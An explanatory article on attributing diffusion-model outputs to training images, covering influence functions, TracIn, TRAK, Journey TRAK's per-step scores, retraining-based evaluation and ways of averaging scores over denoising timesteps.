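# Attributing Generated Images to Training Data by Averaging over Denoising Steps

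## How diffusion models make images and what attribution measures

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, trained one on CIFAR-10, whose training set holds 50,000 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. One of the pictures the model generated shows a horse. Apart from the starting noise, everything in that picture comes from the 50,000 photographs, through the network's parameters. Some of the photographs presumably mattered far more than others. Training-data attribution is an attempt to find out which, by giving each training image a score for how much it contributed to a particular output.

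Much of the practical interest in attribution concerns credit and copyright. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, have in mind artists who want payment or acknowledgement when a model learns from their work. Attribution scores could also help find mislabelled or poisoned training data. Diffusion models complicate attribution because the network runs dozens or hundreds of times to generate each image. A training image can matter at one of those steps and not at another, so a method that reports one score per training image has to combine information across steps.

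### Adding noise and taking it away

The standard recipe, usually shortened to DDPM, comes from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, by Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020). It starts with a fixed procedure for ruining images. Take a clean image $x_0$, viewed as a list of pixel values, and a list $\epsilon$ of the same length, filled with random draws from a standard normal distribution. The noisy version at timestep $t$ is

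$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

The timestep $t$ indexes the noise level, from 1 (almost clean) to 1,000 (almost pure noise), and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as $t$ grows. In the schedule of Ho and colleagues, timestep $t$ adds noise of variance $\beta_t$, which rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of $1-\beta_s$ over all timesteps $s$ up to $t$. With those settings, the clean image enters $x_t$ with a weight of about 0.95 at timestep 100, 0.28 at timestep 500 and 0.006 at timestep 1,000. The formula also lets us take an image straight to timestep 500 with one draw of $\epsilon$, without computing the 499 timesteps before it.

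Training repeats one small exercise. The training program picks a training image, a timestep and a noise list at random, mixes them with the formula, and hands the network the noisy image together with $t$. The network $\epsilon_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, outputs a guess at the noise, and the program nudges $\theta$ to shrink the squared error of the guess. Averaged over timesteps and noise draws, that error is the diffusion loss:

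$$\ell(x_0;\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big\|^2 .$$

Two features of this loss matter for attribution. First, the network uses the same parameters at all 1,000 timesteps, so an update from training on a horse photograph at timestep 700 can also change what the network predicts at timestep 50.

The training loss also counts every timestep equally, which is a design choice. The probability theory behind the model gives a bound on the likelihood of the data in which each timestep has its own weight, with relatively more weight on small timesteps. Ho and colleagues dropped these weights because doing so produced better images. On CIFAR-10, the Fréchet inception distance (FID, a measure of how far a batch of generated images is from real ones, where lower is better) fell from 13.51 to 3.17.

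The quantity the network predicts also affects how much each timestep counts in an average. *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) shows that minimising the error in the predicted noise also minimises the error in the implied estimate of the clean image. That holds at any one timestep, but the two errors differ by a factor of $(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t$, which is about 0.1 at timestep 100 and about 12 at timestep 500, so an average over timesteps depends on which error is used.

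To generate a picture, the sampler runs the process backwards. It draws pure noise $x_{1000}$ and then, for each timestep down to 1, computes

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z .$$

Each step subtracts a little of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and adds fresh random noise $z$ scaled by $\sigma_t$, except at the last step, where no noise is added. The sequence of partly denoised images is the sampling trajectory. Each application of the network is one inference step, and the original method uses 1,000 of them to make an image.

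Later samplers need far fewer. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, noticed that the diffusion loss depends only on how noisy $x_t$ is relative to $x_0$, and not on the path between noise levels. So a sampler can skip timesteps without any retraining. Their method, DDIM, uses the predicted noise to form a guess $\hat x_0$ at the clean image, then jumps to a much lower timestep $s$:

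$$x_s = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

On CIFAR-10 the FID was 13.36 with 10 inference steps, 6.84 with 20, 4.67 with 50 and 4.04 with all 1,000, so 50 steps are enough for most of the improvement. This version of DDIM adds no new noise during sampling, so the starting noise alone determines the image for a given network and choice of steps. Song and colleagues also found that 20 steps and 1,000 steps from the same starting noise usually gave images that differed only in detail.

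Zheng and colleagues trained their CIFAR models on 1,000 timesteps but generated images with 50 inference steps. An attribution method computes gradients at its own set of timesteps, called the attribution timesteps, which may differ from those the sampler visited.

### The leave-one-out question

What does it mean for a photograph to have mattered? Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, gave the answer that most later work builds on: compare the model with the one that would have resulted had the photograph been missing from the training set. Let $f$ be the output function, meaning whatever number computed from the model one wants to explain. Let $\theta$ be the parameters after training on everything and $\theta_{-i}$ the parameters after training without image $i$. The leave-one-out score of image $i$ is

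$$\tau_i = f(\theta) - f(\theta_{-i}).$$

For the horse this would take 50,000 further training runs. Zheng and colleagues judged the method intractable and left it out of their comparison. The results would also be noisy. Two runs on identical data end with different parameters if their random seeds differ, and that variation can easily hide the effect of one photograph in 50,000.

Leave-one-out scores also have a conceptual problem. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out that if the training set holds two near copies of a photograph, deleting either one will probably change nothing, even though the pair has a real effect. Both copies would therefore score near zero.

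Some methods don't estimate the counterfactual. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) scores training images by how closely their patches resemble patches of the generated picture, without using a trained model. Its results come close to those of gradient-based methods on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. Measuring resemblance takes much less computation, but it can't establish whether the model would have generated the same horse without a given photograph, which seems to be what people want to know when they ask about credit.

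Nearly every affordable approximation to leave-one-out starts from the same step. If removing one image moves the parameters only slightly, then $f$ is close to a straight line over that distance, and

$$f(\theta_{-i}) \approx f(\theta) + \nabla f(\theta)\cdot(\theta_{-i}-\theta), \quad\text{so}\quad \tau_i \approx (\theta-\theta_{-i})\cdot\nabla f(\theta).$$

The score is the change in parameters that image $i$ caused, multiplied by the gradient of the output, which measures how sensitive the output is to each parameter. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient. The change in parameters is harder to compute, because finding it exactly requires retraining.

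From here on, a positive score means that the training image helped, so the model's loss on the generated picture is lower with the image than without it. Many studies use a loss $\ell$ as the output function, and because a loss goes down when the model does better, $f$ stands for $-\ell$ in those cases. Garima and colleagues call images with positive scores proponents and images with negative scores opponents. Koh and Liang write the influence function with a minus sign and Zheng and colleagues write it without one, so anyone comparing scores across papers has to check the sign convention.

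### Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the generated picture and $g_i$ the gradient of the loss on training image $i$, both with respect to the parameters. The three best-known estimates all multiply $g$ by $g_i$ but differ in what they put between the two.

The influence function imagines turning the weight of one training image up or down by a tiny amount instead of deleting it. At the end of training, suppose the parameters sit exactly at the minimum of the average loss over $n$ images, where the gradient is zero. Add a small extra weight $w$ on image $i$, and the minimum shifts to a place where the old gradient and $w g_i$ cancel. Solving for the shift gives $-H^{-1}g_i$ per unit of weight, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Deleting the image corresponds to $w=-1/n$, so

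$$\tau_i \approx \frac{1}{n}\, g^\top H^{-1} g_i .$$

Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as measuring how strongly the other training points resist the removal. If image $i$ pulls the parameters in a direction that affects the loss on few other images, removing it moves the parameters a long way. For a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits, they retrained without each of the 500 most influential points, and the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones.

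That derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it, and neither holds for a large network. The size of the Hessian is another obstacle. The CIFAR model of Zheng and colleagues has 35.7 million parameters, modest by today's standards, but its Hessian would have about 1.3 quadrillion entries.

TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, needs no Hessian and no minimum. It follows the training run itself. When the training program takes a step of size $\eta$ on image $i$, the parameters move by $-\eta g_i$, and to first order the loss on the generated picture falls by $\eta\, g\cdot g_i$. If the two gradients point the same way, learning from image $i$ also improved the model on the generated picture; if they point in opposite directions, it made things worse. Adding these effects over every step that used image $i$ would mean storing the whole run, so in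 practice TracIn uses a handful of saved copies of the parameters, called checkpoints:

$$\tau_i = \sum_{k} \eta_k\; g^{(k)}\cdot g_i^{(k)},$$

where $k$ runs over the checkpoints. In a small digit classifier, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the first-order estimate for a training step and the real change in loss, so the straight-line approximation did little harm there. The gaps between checkpoints are a separate source of error, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, notes.

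In TracIn's ideal form, the scores of all training images add up to the total drop in loss over training, so each image gets a share of that drop. Two near copies would get similar shares, whereas leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) later adapted TracIn to diffusion models.

TRAK (tracing with the randomly-projected after kernel), from *TRAK* (2023), returns to the form of the influence function and reduces the computation it requires. The method treats the trained network as if it were linear in its parameters and shrinks every gradient with a random projection. It replaces each gradient $g$ with $P^\top g$, where $P$ is a matrix of random numbers with one row for each parameter and $k$ columns. Each of the $k$ new entries is a randomly weighted sum of all the old ones. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees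 that this approximately preserves dot products between vectors, up to a constant scale, as long as $k$ is large enough. Zheng and colleagues used $k=32{,}768$, roughly a thousandth of the parameter count.

Write $\phi = P^\top g$ and $\phi_i = P^\top g_i$ for the shortened gradients, and stack all the $\phi_i$ as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$. When the output function is the training loss itself, the TRAK score is

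$$\tau_i = \phi^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i .$$

The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ replaces the Hessian and has about a billion entries, so it fits on ordinary hardware. For other output functions, the formula has an extra factor that converts between the output and the loss. TRAK can average the scores over several trained models to cancel some of the randomness of training. Georgiev and colleagues used 100 models for CIFAR-10, while Zheng and colleagues mostly used only the model whose images they wanted to explain.

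### Testing the scores by retraining

All three formulas rely on approximations that nobody can fully justify for deep networks, so researchers check the scores against retrained models, usually with one of two tests.

To compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS), researchers draw many random subsets of the training set, often each containing half of the images, and train new models on each subset. Evaluating the output function on these models gives the true value for each subset. The predicted value is the sum of the attribution scores of the images in the subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and true values. It is 1 if the two orderings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.

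In this invented example, there are only four training images, A, B, C and D. Their scores for the generated horse are 5, 2, 1 and −1, and someone retrains the model on four subsets of two images each.

| Images kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Loss on the horse after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7 | 1 | 0.030 | 1 |
| A, D | 4 | 2 | 0.036 | 3 |
| B, C | 3 | 3 | 0.034 | 2 |
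| C, D | 0 | 4 | 0.041 | 4 |

Rank 1 is the best fit, so it goes to the lowest loss. The scores give the correct first and last ranks but swap the middle two. The rank differences are therefore 0, 1, 1 and 0, and Spearman's formula gives $1 - 6\cdot 2/(4\cdot 15) = 0.8$. Papers tend to multiply this by 100 and report it as 80. Real values are much lower. With 100 attribution timesteps, TRAK averaged 10.33 on images generated by the CIFAR-10 model of Zheng and colleagues.

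Setting up the test takes a lot of compute. Georgiev and colleagues trained 500 models, five on each of 100 subsets, though the same models can be reused for every generated image and every attribution method. The test only checks predictions of the chosen output function, so a good LDS is only as useful as that function.

The removal test measures changes in the picture itself. The researcher deletes the highest-scoring training images, retrains, and generates again from the same random seed. Georgiev and colleagues rely on the fact that two diffusion models trained on the same data tend to produce similar pictures from the same seed. If the new picture is very different, the deleted images were important for the old one. Zheng and colleagues deleted the top 1,000 images and measured the change for 60 pictures by pixel distance and by similarity according to CLIP, a network that compares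 the content of images. They also deleted 1,000 random images as a control, because retraining on less data changes the picture somewhat whichever images are removed. Deleting many images at once also partly avoids the problem of near copies, because near copies have nearly the same gradients, so a gradient-based method tends to rank them together and they tend to be deleted together.

### What counts as the output

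The choice of $f$ is fairly natural for a classifier, because the network takes a photograph and returns a probability for "horse" in a single pass. A diffusion model instead predicts a noise value for every pixel and colour channel at each inference step. That is 3,072 numbers per step for a CIFAR-sized picture and more than 150,000 over 50 steps, none of them comparable to the classifier's probability. The two difficulties Xie and colleagues name are that the model works through a sequence of timesteps instead of mapping an input to an output at once, and that there is no label for judging whether an output got better or worse.

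Using the pixels of the finished picture would mean computing gradients for thousands of values and passing them back through every inference step. The probability that the model generates this exact picture is a single number, and Georgiev and colleagues would have liked to use something close to it, but its gradient takes too much computation. They instead use the diffusion loss, which is related to that probability through the bound mentioned earlier, and evaluate it at one timestep at a time on the model's current guess at the clean image. Zheng and colleagues evaluate the loss on the finished picture and average it over timesteps. They add fresh noise to the picture of the horse and measure how well the network removes it, so the re-noised images need not lie on the trajectory that produced the picture.

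Even a perfect measure of how training images influence a whole picture would combine their effects on different aspects of it. Georgiev and colleagues observe that some training images may account for the background and others for the object in front of it. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) gives different parts of the network different weights in the attribution. For a generated watercolour of the Pokémon Eevee in a bamboo forest, this method retrieves separate sets of training images for the subject, the style and the background.

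Researchers haven't agreed on what attribution should measure. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) lists methods based on gradients of the denoising loss, projected features, sampling trajectories and changes in the model's predictive distribution. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) propose another quantity, a "local score discrepancy", in part because it applies to newer kinds of diffusion model as well as to DDPM. They again estimate it by comparing gradients through an intermediate matrix.

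## Attributing a single denoising step

Suppose the sampler has reached timestep 600 while making the picture of the horse. The partly denoised image $x_{600}$ still looks mostly like noise. If we save it and let the sampler finish from there many times, we get a different picture each time, because the DDPM sampler adds random noise at almost every step. Some of the pictures might show a horse and others a deer.

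Georgiev and colleagues built their attribution method on this spread of outcomes. They score the training images separately at each step by their effect on the pictures the model could still generate from that point. Zheng and colleagues call the method Journey TRAK, and *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* still used it as a baseline in October 2026.

### The pictures still reachable from a noisy image

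Let $p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_t)$ be the distribution of finished pictures when sampling resumes from $x_t$. This distribution narrows during sampling, from everything the model can generate at the start to only the finished picture at the end. Since $x_t$ contains all the information from earlier steps that affects the rest of sampling, the narrowing during a step measures what that step contributed.

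At each timestep, Georgiev and colleagues ask which training images make the model more or less likely to generate pictures from this distribution. They give several reasons for attributing this distribution rather than the finished picture. One is that computing the gradient through one denoising step takes a single backward pass. They also found that different features of a picture form at different steps, so scores for separate steps might distinguish the photographs that influenced the horse from those that influenced the grass.

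The definition takes $x_t$ as given, though. A training image may have had a large effect on how the sampler got to $x_{300}$, and the score at timestep 300 isn't designed to measure that.

It also needs a random sampler, because deterministic DDIM can reach only one finished image from any $x_t$. In *Critical windows*, Li and Chen (2024) use a related experiment without this restriction. They take a finished image, add fresh noise up to some level, and denoise it again. This doesn't require the original sampling trajectory, but the added noise may itself change features of the image. They therefore expect a feature to survive less noise in their experiment than in Georgiev and colleagues' experiment.

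### Computing a single-step score

Drawing pictures from $p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_t)$ can take up to 1,000 network applications per picture. Georgiev and colleagues instead use a one-step estimate of the finished picture:

$$\hat x_0^t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

This is the noising formula solved for the clean image, with the network's prediction in place of the true noise. The result approximates the average of all the pictures reachable from $x_t$, and an average of many different pictures is blurry. *The geometry of diffusion guidance* (2023) explains that the estimate is close to the mean of the entire dataset at the highest noise levels and sharpens as the noise falls. Dividing by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ also magnifies errors in the predicted noise, by more than 150 times at timestep 1,000.

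For the horse at timestep 575, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Run the network once on $x_{575}$ and compute the estimate $\hat x_0^{575}$.
2. Draw 20 fresh noise lists $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_{20}$ and mix each with the estimate at the noise level of timestep 575. This gives 20 noisy copies of the estimate. The original $x_{575}$ is not one of them.
3. Run the network on the copies and add up its squared errors:

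$$\ell_t = \sum_{j=1}^{20}\Big\|\epsilon_j-\epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat x_0^t+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_j,\;t\big)\Big\|^2 .$$

4. Compute the gradient of $\ell_t$ with respect to the parameters and shorten it with a random projection. Call the result $\phi_t$.
5. Combine $\phi_t$ with the shortened gradient $\phi_i$ of each training image, using the TRAK formula.
6. Repeat all of this with other models trained on the same data, and average the scores.

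With $M$ models, the single-step score of training image $i$ is

$$\tau_i(t)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\phi_t^{(m)}\big)^\top\big(\Phi_m^\top\Phi_m\big)^{-1}\phi_i^{(m)} .$$

The method relies on two substitutions. It replaces a distribution of pictures with one blurry average, $\hat x_0^t$, and it replaces the probability of generating a picture, which Georgiev and colleagues would have preferred to use, with the denoising loss $\ell_t$. They say that better substitutes for both could improve the scores. The blurring is presumably most harmful at large timesteps, where $\hat x_0^t$ may look nothing like any picture the model would generate.

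A diffusion model outputs a whole image, so computing the training gradients $\phi_i$ by applying TRAK directly would require a separate gradient for every pixel of every training image. Georgiev and colleagues instead use the gradient of each training image's loss, which is a single vector, because the image affects the parameters only through this gradient. The gradient varies a lot with the random noise and timestep, so they average the loss over several random draws of both before computing the gradient.

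As a result, the timestep $t$ applies only to the generated picture. The score at timestep 575 estimates how training on a photograph, at a mixture of noise levels, affected the network's performance at timestep 575. Including updates from other timesteps makes sense because all timesteps share the same parameters, but it means that even a single-step score averages over timesteps on the training side.

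This design also saves a lot of computation because the same training gradients can be used for every timestep and every generated picture. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 100 models and 50,000 training images, so they needed 5 million training gradients, each shortened to 4,096 numbers. A new timestep needs only 100 new gradients, one per model. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) provide the training gradients in the accompanying code library, *journey TRAK*, so other researchers can score new pictures quickly.

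Georgiev and colleagues applied the same procedure to latent diffusion models, which denoise a compressed version of an image and then decode it into pixels. These models also take a text prompt. The researchers trained the models on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and reduced each gradient to 16,384 numbers. The main text of their paper reports 50 COCO models, but the appendix reports 20.

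### When the horse appears

To find out when the horse forms, Georgiev and colleagues resumed sampling from different points along the trajectory and used a classifier to estimate how likely the resulting images were to show a horse. The probability rose steeply between about timestep 650 and timestep 500. A sampler that covers 1,000 timesteps in 50 even steps would cross that range in seven or eight steps.

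The pattern seems to hold across pictures and classifiers. Georgiev and colleagues repeated the measurement on other CIFAR-10 pictures with three classifiers: a standard image network, a version trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, and CLIP. In each case the probability of the picture's class rose within a short interval.

They also tried a version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, with the prompt "A woman sitting on a unique chair beside a vase". From each step, they generated 60 finished pictures and used CLIP to judge which of two descriptions, such as "white blouse" or "dark blouse", fitted each picture better. The features appeared at different steps, but each one usually appeared quickly.

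It may seem odd that removing noise a little at a time produces such abrupt changes. An invented example makes it less surprising. Suppose a model generates two kinds of picture equally often, and that each kind forms a round cloud of points with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Let $D$ be the distance between the centres of the clouds. The noising formula keeps the spread of each cloud at 1 but pulls the centres together, to a distance of $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,D$. For a noisy image at the centre of the first cloud, the probability that the finished picture will be of the first kind is

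$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar\alpha_t D^2/2}} .$$

With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, this gives the following values for two kinds that are far apart and two that are closer together.

| Timestep | $\bar\alpha_t$ | Horse or deer ($D=10$) | Brown or black horse ($D=4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.0003 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 700 | 0.007 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 600 | 0.026 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 0.079 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
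| 400 | 0.195 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 300 | 0.396 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Between timesteps 700 and 500, $\bar\alpha_t$ grows about elevenfold and the choice between horse and deer goes from nearly undecided to nearly certain. The horse's colour is still uncertain at timestep 500, because brown and black horses lie closer together than horses and deer do, so less noise can hide the difference.

Li and Chen proved a more general result of this kind, and they call the short intervals critical windows. Suppose we add noise to a picture of a brown cat and then denoise it. With enough noise, brown cats become indistinguishable from other cats, so the new picture may show a cat of any colour. With still more noise, cats begin to overlap with other animals, and the new picture may not show a cat at all. The window is the range of noise levels between these two boundaries, where the result is a cat but its colour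 is not fixed. Li and Chen show that the lower boundary depends mainly on the logarithm of the largest distance between kinds of cat, and the upper boundary mainly on the logarithm of the smallest distance between cats and everything else. So the window exists when cats are much more like each other than like other animals.

Their proof assumes a perfectly trained model and data made up of groups that each have a single well-behaved peak. In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) removed the assumption about the shape of the groups and extended the theory to language models, with error bounds that don't grow with the number of pixels. The theory gives good reason to expect short windows in many generative models, but finding that a particular model's horses form between timesteps 650 and 500 still requires measuring that model.

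### How the most influential images change

The training images with the most extreme scores changed over the same interval. According to *How Training Data Guides Diffusion Models*, a blog post about the method, none of the top influencers contained horses before the probability of a horse began to rise. Around timestep 600, the images with the highest positive scores showed horses and those with the most negative scores did not. After the probability reached 100%, both groups showed horses.

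Georgiev and colleagues offer an explanation for the surprising last finding, that photographs of horses count against a picture of a horse. They suggest that by timestep 500 nothing can turn the picture into a deer, so the images with negative scores work against features that are still undecided, such as the horse's colour. Photographs of other animals may no longer matter. On MS COCO, Georgiev and colleagues also saw that the images with negative scores looked more and more like the generated picture towards the end of sampling.

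This explanation fits the probabilities well, but Georgiev and colleagues offer it as an intuition and did not test it separately. It also relies on inspecting the highest- and lowest-scoring images for a few pictures. *TRAK* warns that such inspection is subjective and often unreliable, because two images can look alike even when one has little effect on how the model handles the other.

If the interpretation is right, though, scores from around timestep 600 should show which photographs led to the horse, and scores from later steps should show which ones influenced its colour.

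Choosing a timestep doesn't separate two features that form at the same time. For example, the blog post describes a generated picture with a motorcycle and a stop sign, which may form over overlapping steps. For such cases, Georgiev and colleagues compute $\ell_t$ from only the squared errors inside a hand-drawn mask, such as one around the motorcycle. With the mask on the motorcycle, the highest-scoring training images contained motorcycles, and with the mask on the background, they had similar backgrounds. Georgiev and colleagues showed this on a few COCO pictures at timestep 400, again judging the results by inspection.

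### Testing the scores at individual steps

For a more objective test, Georgiev and colleagues computed the LDS separately at every hundredth timestep, with $\ell_t$ as the output function. They also tested two simple baselines that don't use gradients. One ranks training images by CLIP similarity to the target, and the other by pixel similarity.

On CIFAR-10, pixel similarity did surprisingly well, especially at large timesteps, near the start of sampling. This may be because the estimate $\hat x_0^t$ is so blurry there that it shows little more than broad patches of colour, which pixel similarity captures. On both datasets, only TRAK made useful predictions along the entire trajectory.

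The test does not check either substitution. If a training image changed which pictures were reachable from $x_t$ but barely changed $\ell_t$, the LDS would not reveal the mistake.

Georgiev and colleagues therefore ran another test that looks at the reachable pictures directly. They took 50 generated pictures from each dataset and computed the training scores at timestep 400. For each picture they deleted the 200, 500 or 1,000 highest-scoring training images and trained a new model on the rest. They then compared two sets of 5,000 finished pictures, both starting from the same $x_{400}$:

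- For one set, the original model carried out all the remaining steps.
- For the other, the new model took over from timestep 400 to timestep 300, and the original model did everything after that.

The FID between the two sets measures how much the deletions changed the distribution. Two models trained on the same data also differ a little, so Georgiev and colleagues reported how much this FID exceeded the one they got with models retrained on the full dataset.

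The swap lasts only 100 timesteps because the scores concern only the steps around 400. If the new model handled the whole generation, the result would also include its effects at every other step. Swapping it in for a single step would be more exact, but the effect might be too small to measure, so Georgiev and colleagues use 100 steps and assume that the scores change little between timesteps 400 and 300.

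For all three numbers of deleted images, removing the images that TRAK ranked highest changed the distribution more than removing the images most similar by CLIP or by pixels. This test gives stronger evidence than the LDS because it involves no choice of output function, but it takes much more computation. Each combination of picture and number of deletions needs its own model, so testing one method on one dataset took 150 training runs, and the models can't be reused for another method.

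However, this result is narrower in scope than the LDS because Georgiev and colleagues ran the test only at timestep 400. By then, the horse picture was already certain to show a horse, so deletions would probably affect mostly the animal's colour and other details. A swap between timesteps 650 and 500 would have tested more directly whether the scores identify the photographs responsible for the horse. The baselines were also fairly weak. The comparison includes neither random deletions nor other gradient-based methods such as TracIn, so it shows that the TRAK scores carry more information than visual similarity, but not that they are the best available for a single step.

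### One ranking for every step

For a CIFAR-10 picture made with 50 inference steps, the method can produce 50 rankings of the 50,000 training images, or 2.5 million scores. The COCO models used 1,000 inference steps, so the method could produce 1,000 rankings for each of their pictures.

Separate scores for each step may be useful to a researcher studying how a picture forms. But an artist who asks how much a photograph contributed to a picture presumably wants a single answer, and it isn't obvious which step to use. The scores at timestep 600 may correctly attribute the presence of the horse but not its colour. The same photograph may even rank among the most helpful images at one step and among the most harmful at a distant one.

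Georgiev and colleagues had the same problem when they tested whether a retrained model would still generate the original image from the same seed. They needed one list of training images to delete for the whole generation, and they took it from timestep 300. In their conclusion, they leave attribution of the full diffusion process to future work.

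## Ways to average over denoising steps

Researchers who wanted a single score from Journey TRAK averaged its scores over the whole generation. Zheng and colleagues did this to compare it with methods that give each training image one score. In the notation used so far, their formula is

$$\tau_i=\frac{1}{T'}\sum_{t}\phi_t^\top\big(\Phi^\top\Phi+\lambda I\big)^{-1}\phi_i .$$

The sum runs over the $T'=50$ inference steps that produced the picture, and $\phi_t$ is now the shortened gradient for the partly denoised image $x_t$. The term $\lambda I$ adds $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the matrix, which keeps the inverse numerically stable.

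Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024) used the same average as a baseline in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*. They specify that $\phi_t$ uses the loss at timestep $t$ alone, while $\phi_i$ uses the ordinary diffusion loss, which they average over 100 evenly spaced timesteps with one noise draw each. They generated their images in 100 inference steps, so their $T'$ is presumably 100.

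This baseline differs from the original method in more than the averaging. Both groups compute gradients on one model instead of averaging over many models. They also mostly generate pictures with deterministic DDIM, which removes the spread of reachable pictures that motivated the original method. Georgiev and colleagues considered only DDPM samplers, though they expected the derivation to extend easily to others. Later results reported for "Journey TRAK" may come from either version, so it helps to check which one was used.

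The formula also leaves open how to apply the diffusion loss to $x_t$, which is already noisy, because the loss starts by adding noise to its input. Applying it directly to $x_t$ at timestep 500 would produce an image about as noisy as one at timestep 700, but the network would still receive 500 as its timestep. Georgiev and colleagues avoid this by adding the noise to the one-step estimate $\hat x_0^t$, and the averaged version presumably does the same.

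Averaging over timesteps requires choosing which noisy images to use, whether to combine scores or gradients, and how much weight to give each timestep. Some of these choices don't affect the result, while others change what the score means.

### Trajectory images and re-noised images

The averaged form of Journey TRAK uses noisy images from the sampling trajectory. Most other methods add noise to the finished image, which is more convenient because it works for any image, including a real photograph or a generated image whose random seed is lost. Zheng and colleagues scored training images for 1,000 held-out photographs as well as for generated images. Their tables have no Journey TRAK results for the photographs because those have no sampling trajectory.

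With a perfect network and a random sampler that takes many small steps, sampling would reverse the noising process almost exactly. Each $x_t$ would then look like another noisy version of the finished picture, so the two kinds of image would be nearly interchangeable at any one timestep. The main difference would be that the trajectory supplies only one noisy image per timestep, while re-noising can supply as many as needed.

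With deterministic DDIM, the noisy images on the sampling trajectory differ from re-noised copies of the final image even if the network is perfect. Suppose each image is a single pixel whose value follows a standard normal distribution. The noising formula keeps the standard deviation at 1 for every timestep, and DDIM with very small steps leaves the pixel unchanged. A pixel that ends at 2 was therefore also 2 at timestep 500 and in the starting noise. Re-noising it to timestep 500 gives values with a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.96, so the trajectory's value of 2 is 1.5 standard deviations above that mean.

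The difference matters most at large timesteps. At timestep 900, a re-noised image of a horse contains almost no trace of the horse, and denoising it might well produce a deer. The trajectory image at timestep 900 looks just as much like noise, but DDIM turns it into this particular horse.

Text-to-image models add another difference, because they usually rely on classifier-free guidance to make pictures follow the prompt more closely. At each inference step, the sampler runs the network once with the prompt $c$ and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

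$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big).$$

With $w=1$, this is the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Zheng and colleagues used $w=7.5$ to generate paintings with a version of Stable Diffusion they had fine-tuned on ArtBench, a collection of artworks in ten styles. The sampler then follows predictions the network wasn't trained to make directly. Even with a perfect network, the noisy images along a guided trajectory generally don't have the same distribution as noisy versions of the finished paintings.

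The choice depends on what the score should explain. Trajectory images reproduce the conditions under which the model made the painting, while re-noised images are used to measure how well the model fits the finished painting, under conditions closer to those of training. Neither choice accounts for guidance. At $w=7.5$, the prediction without the prompt enters the update with a weight of $-6.5$, but the diffusion loss for a prompted picture has no term for that prediction. A training image could therefore affect the painting in a way that the loss does not measure.

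### Averaging scores or gradients

Call the gradient for the generated picture the query gradient. Suppose that the training gradient $\phi_i$ and the matrix $K=(\Phi^\top\Phi+\lambda I)^{-1}$ stay the same whatever the query's timestep. If timestep $t$ has weight $w_t$ and the weights add up to 1, the averaged score is

$$\sum_t w_t\,\tau_i(t)=\sum_t w_t\,\phi_t^\top K\phi_i=\Big(\sum_t w_t\,\phi_t\Big)^{\!\top} K\phi_i=\bar\phi^\top K\phi_i .$$

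Since $K$ and $\phi_i$ don't depend on $t$, they factor out of the sum, so averaging the single-step scores gives exactly the same score as averaging the query gradients first.

The random projection is also linear, so shortening the average of several gradients gives the same vector as averaging the shortened gradients. The gradient of an average loss is likewise the average of the gradients. Researchers can therefore average the losses, the gradients, the shortened gradients or the scores, whichever takes the least compute. Zheng and colleagues average the full gradients and then project once per image. With several models, this equivalence holds for each model separately, because each has its own parameters and its own $K$.

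The averaged form of Journey TRAK is therefore closely related to ordinary TRAK. Both use the same kind of training gradients and the same matrix. They differ only in the query gradient, which Journey TRAK computes from 50 trajectory images and ordinary TRAK computes from re-noised images at evenly spaced timesteps.

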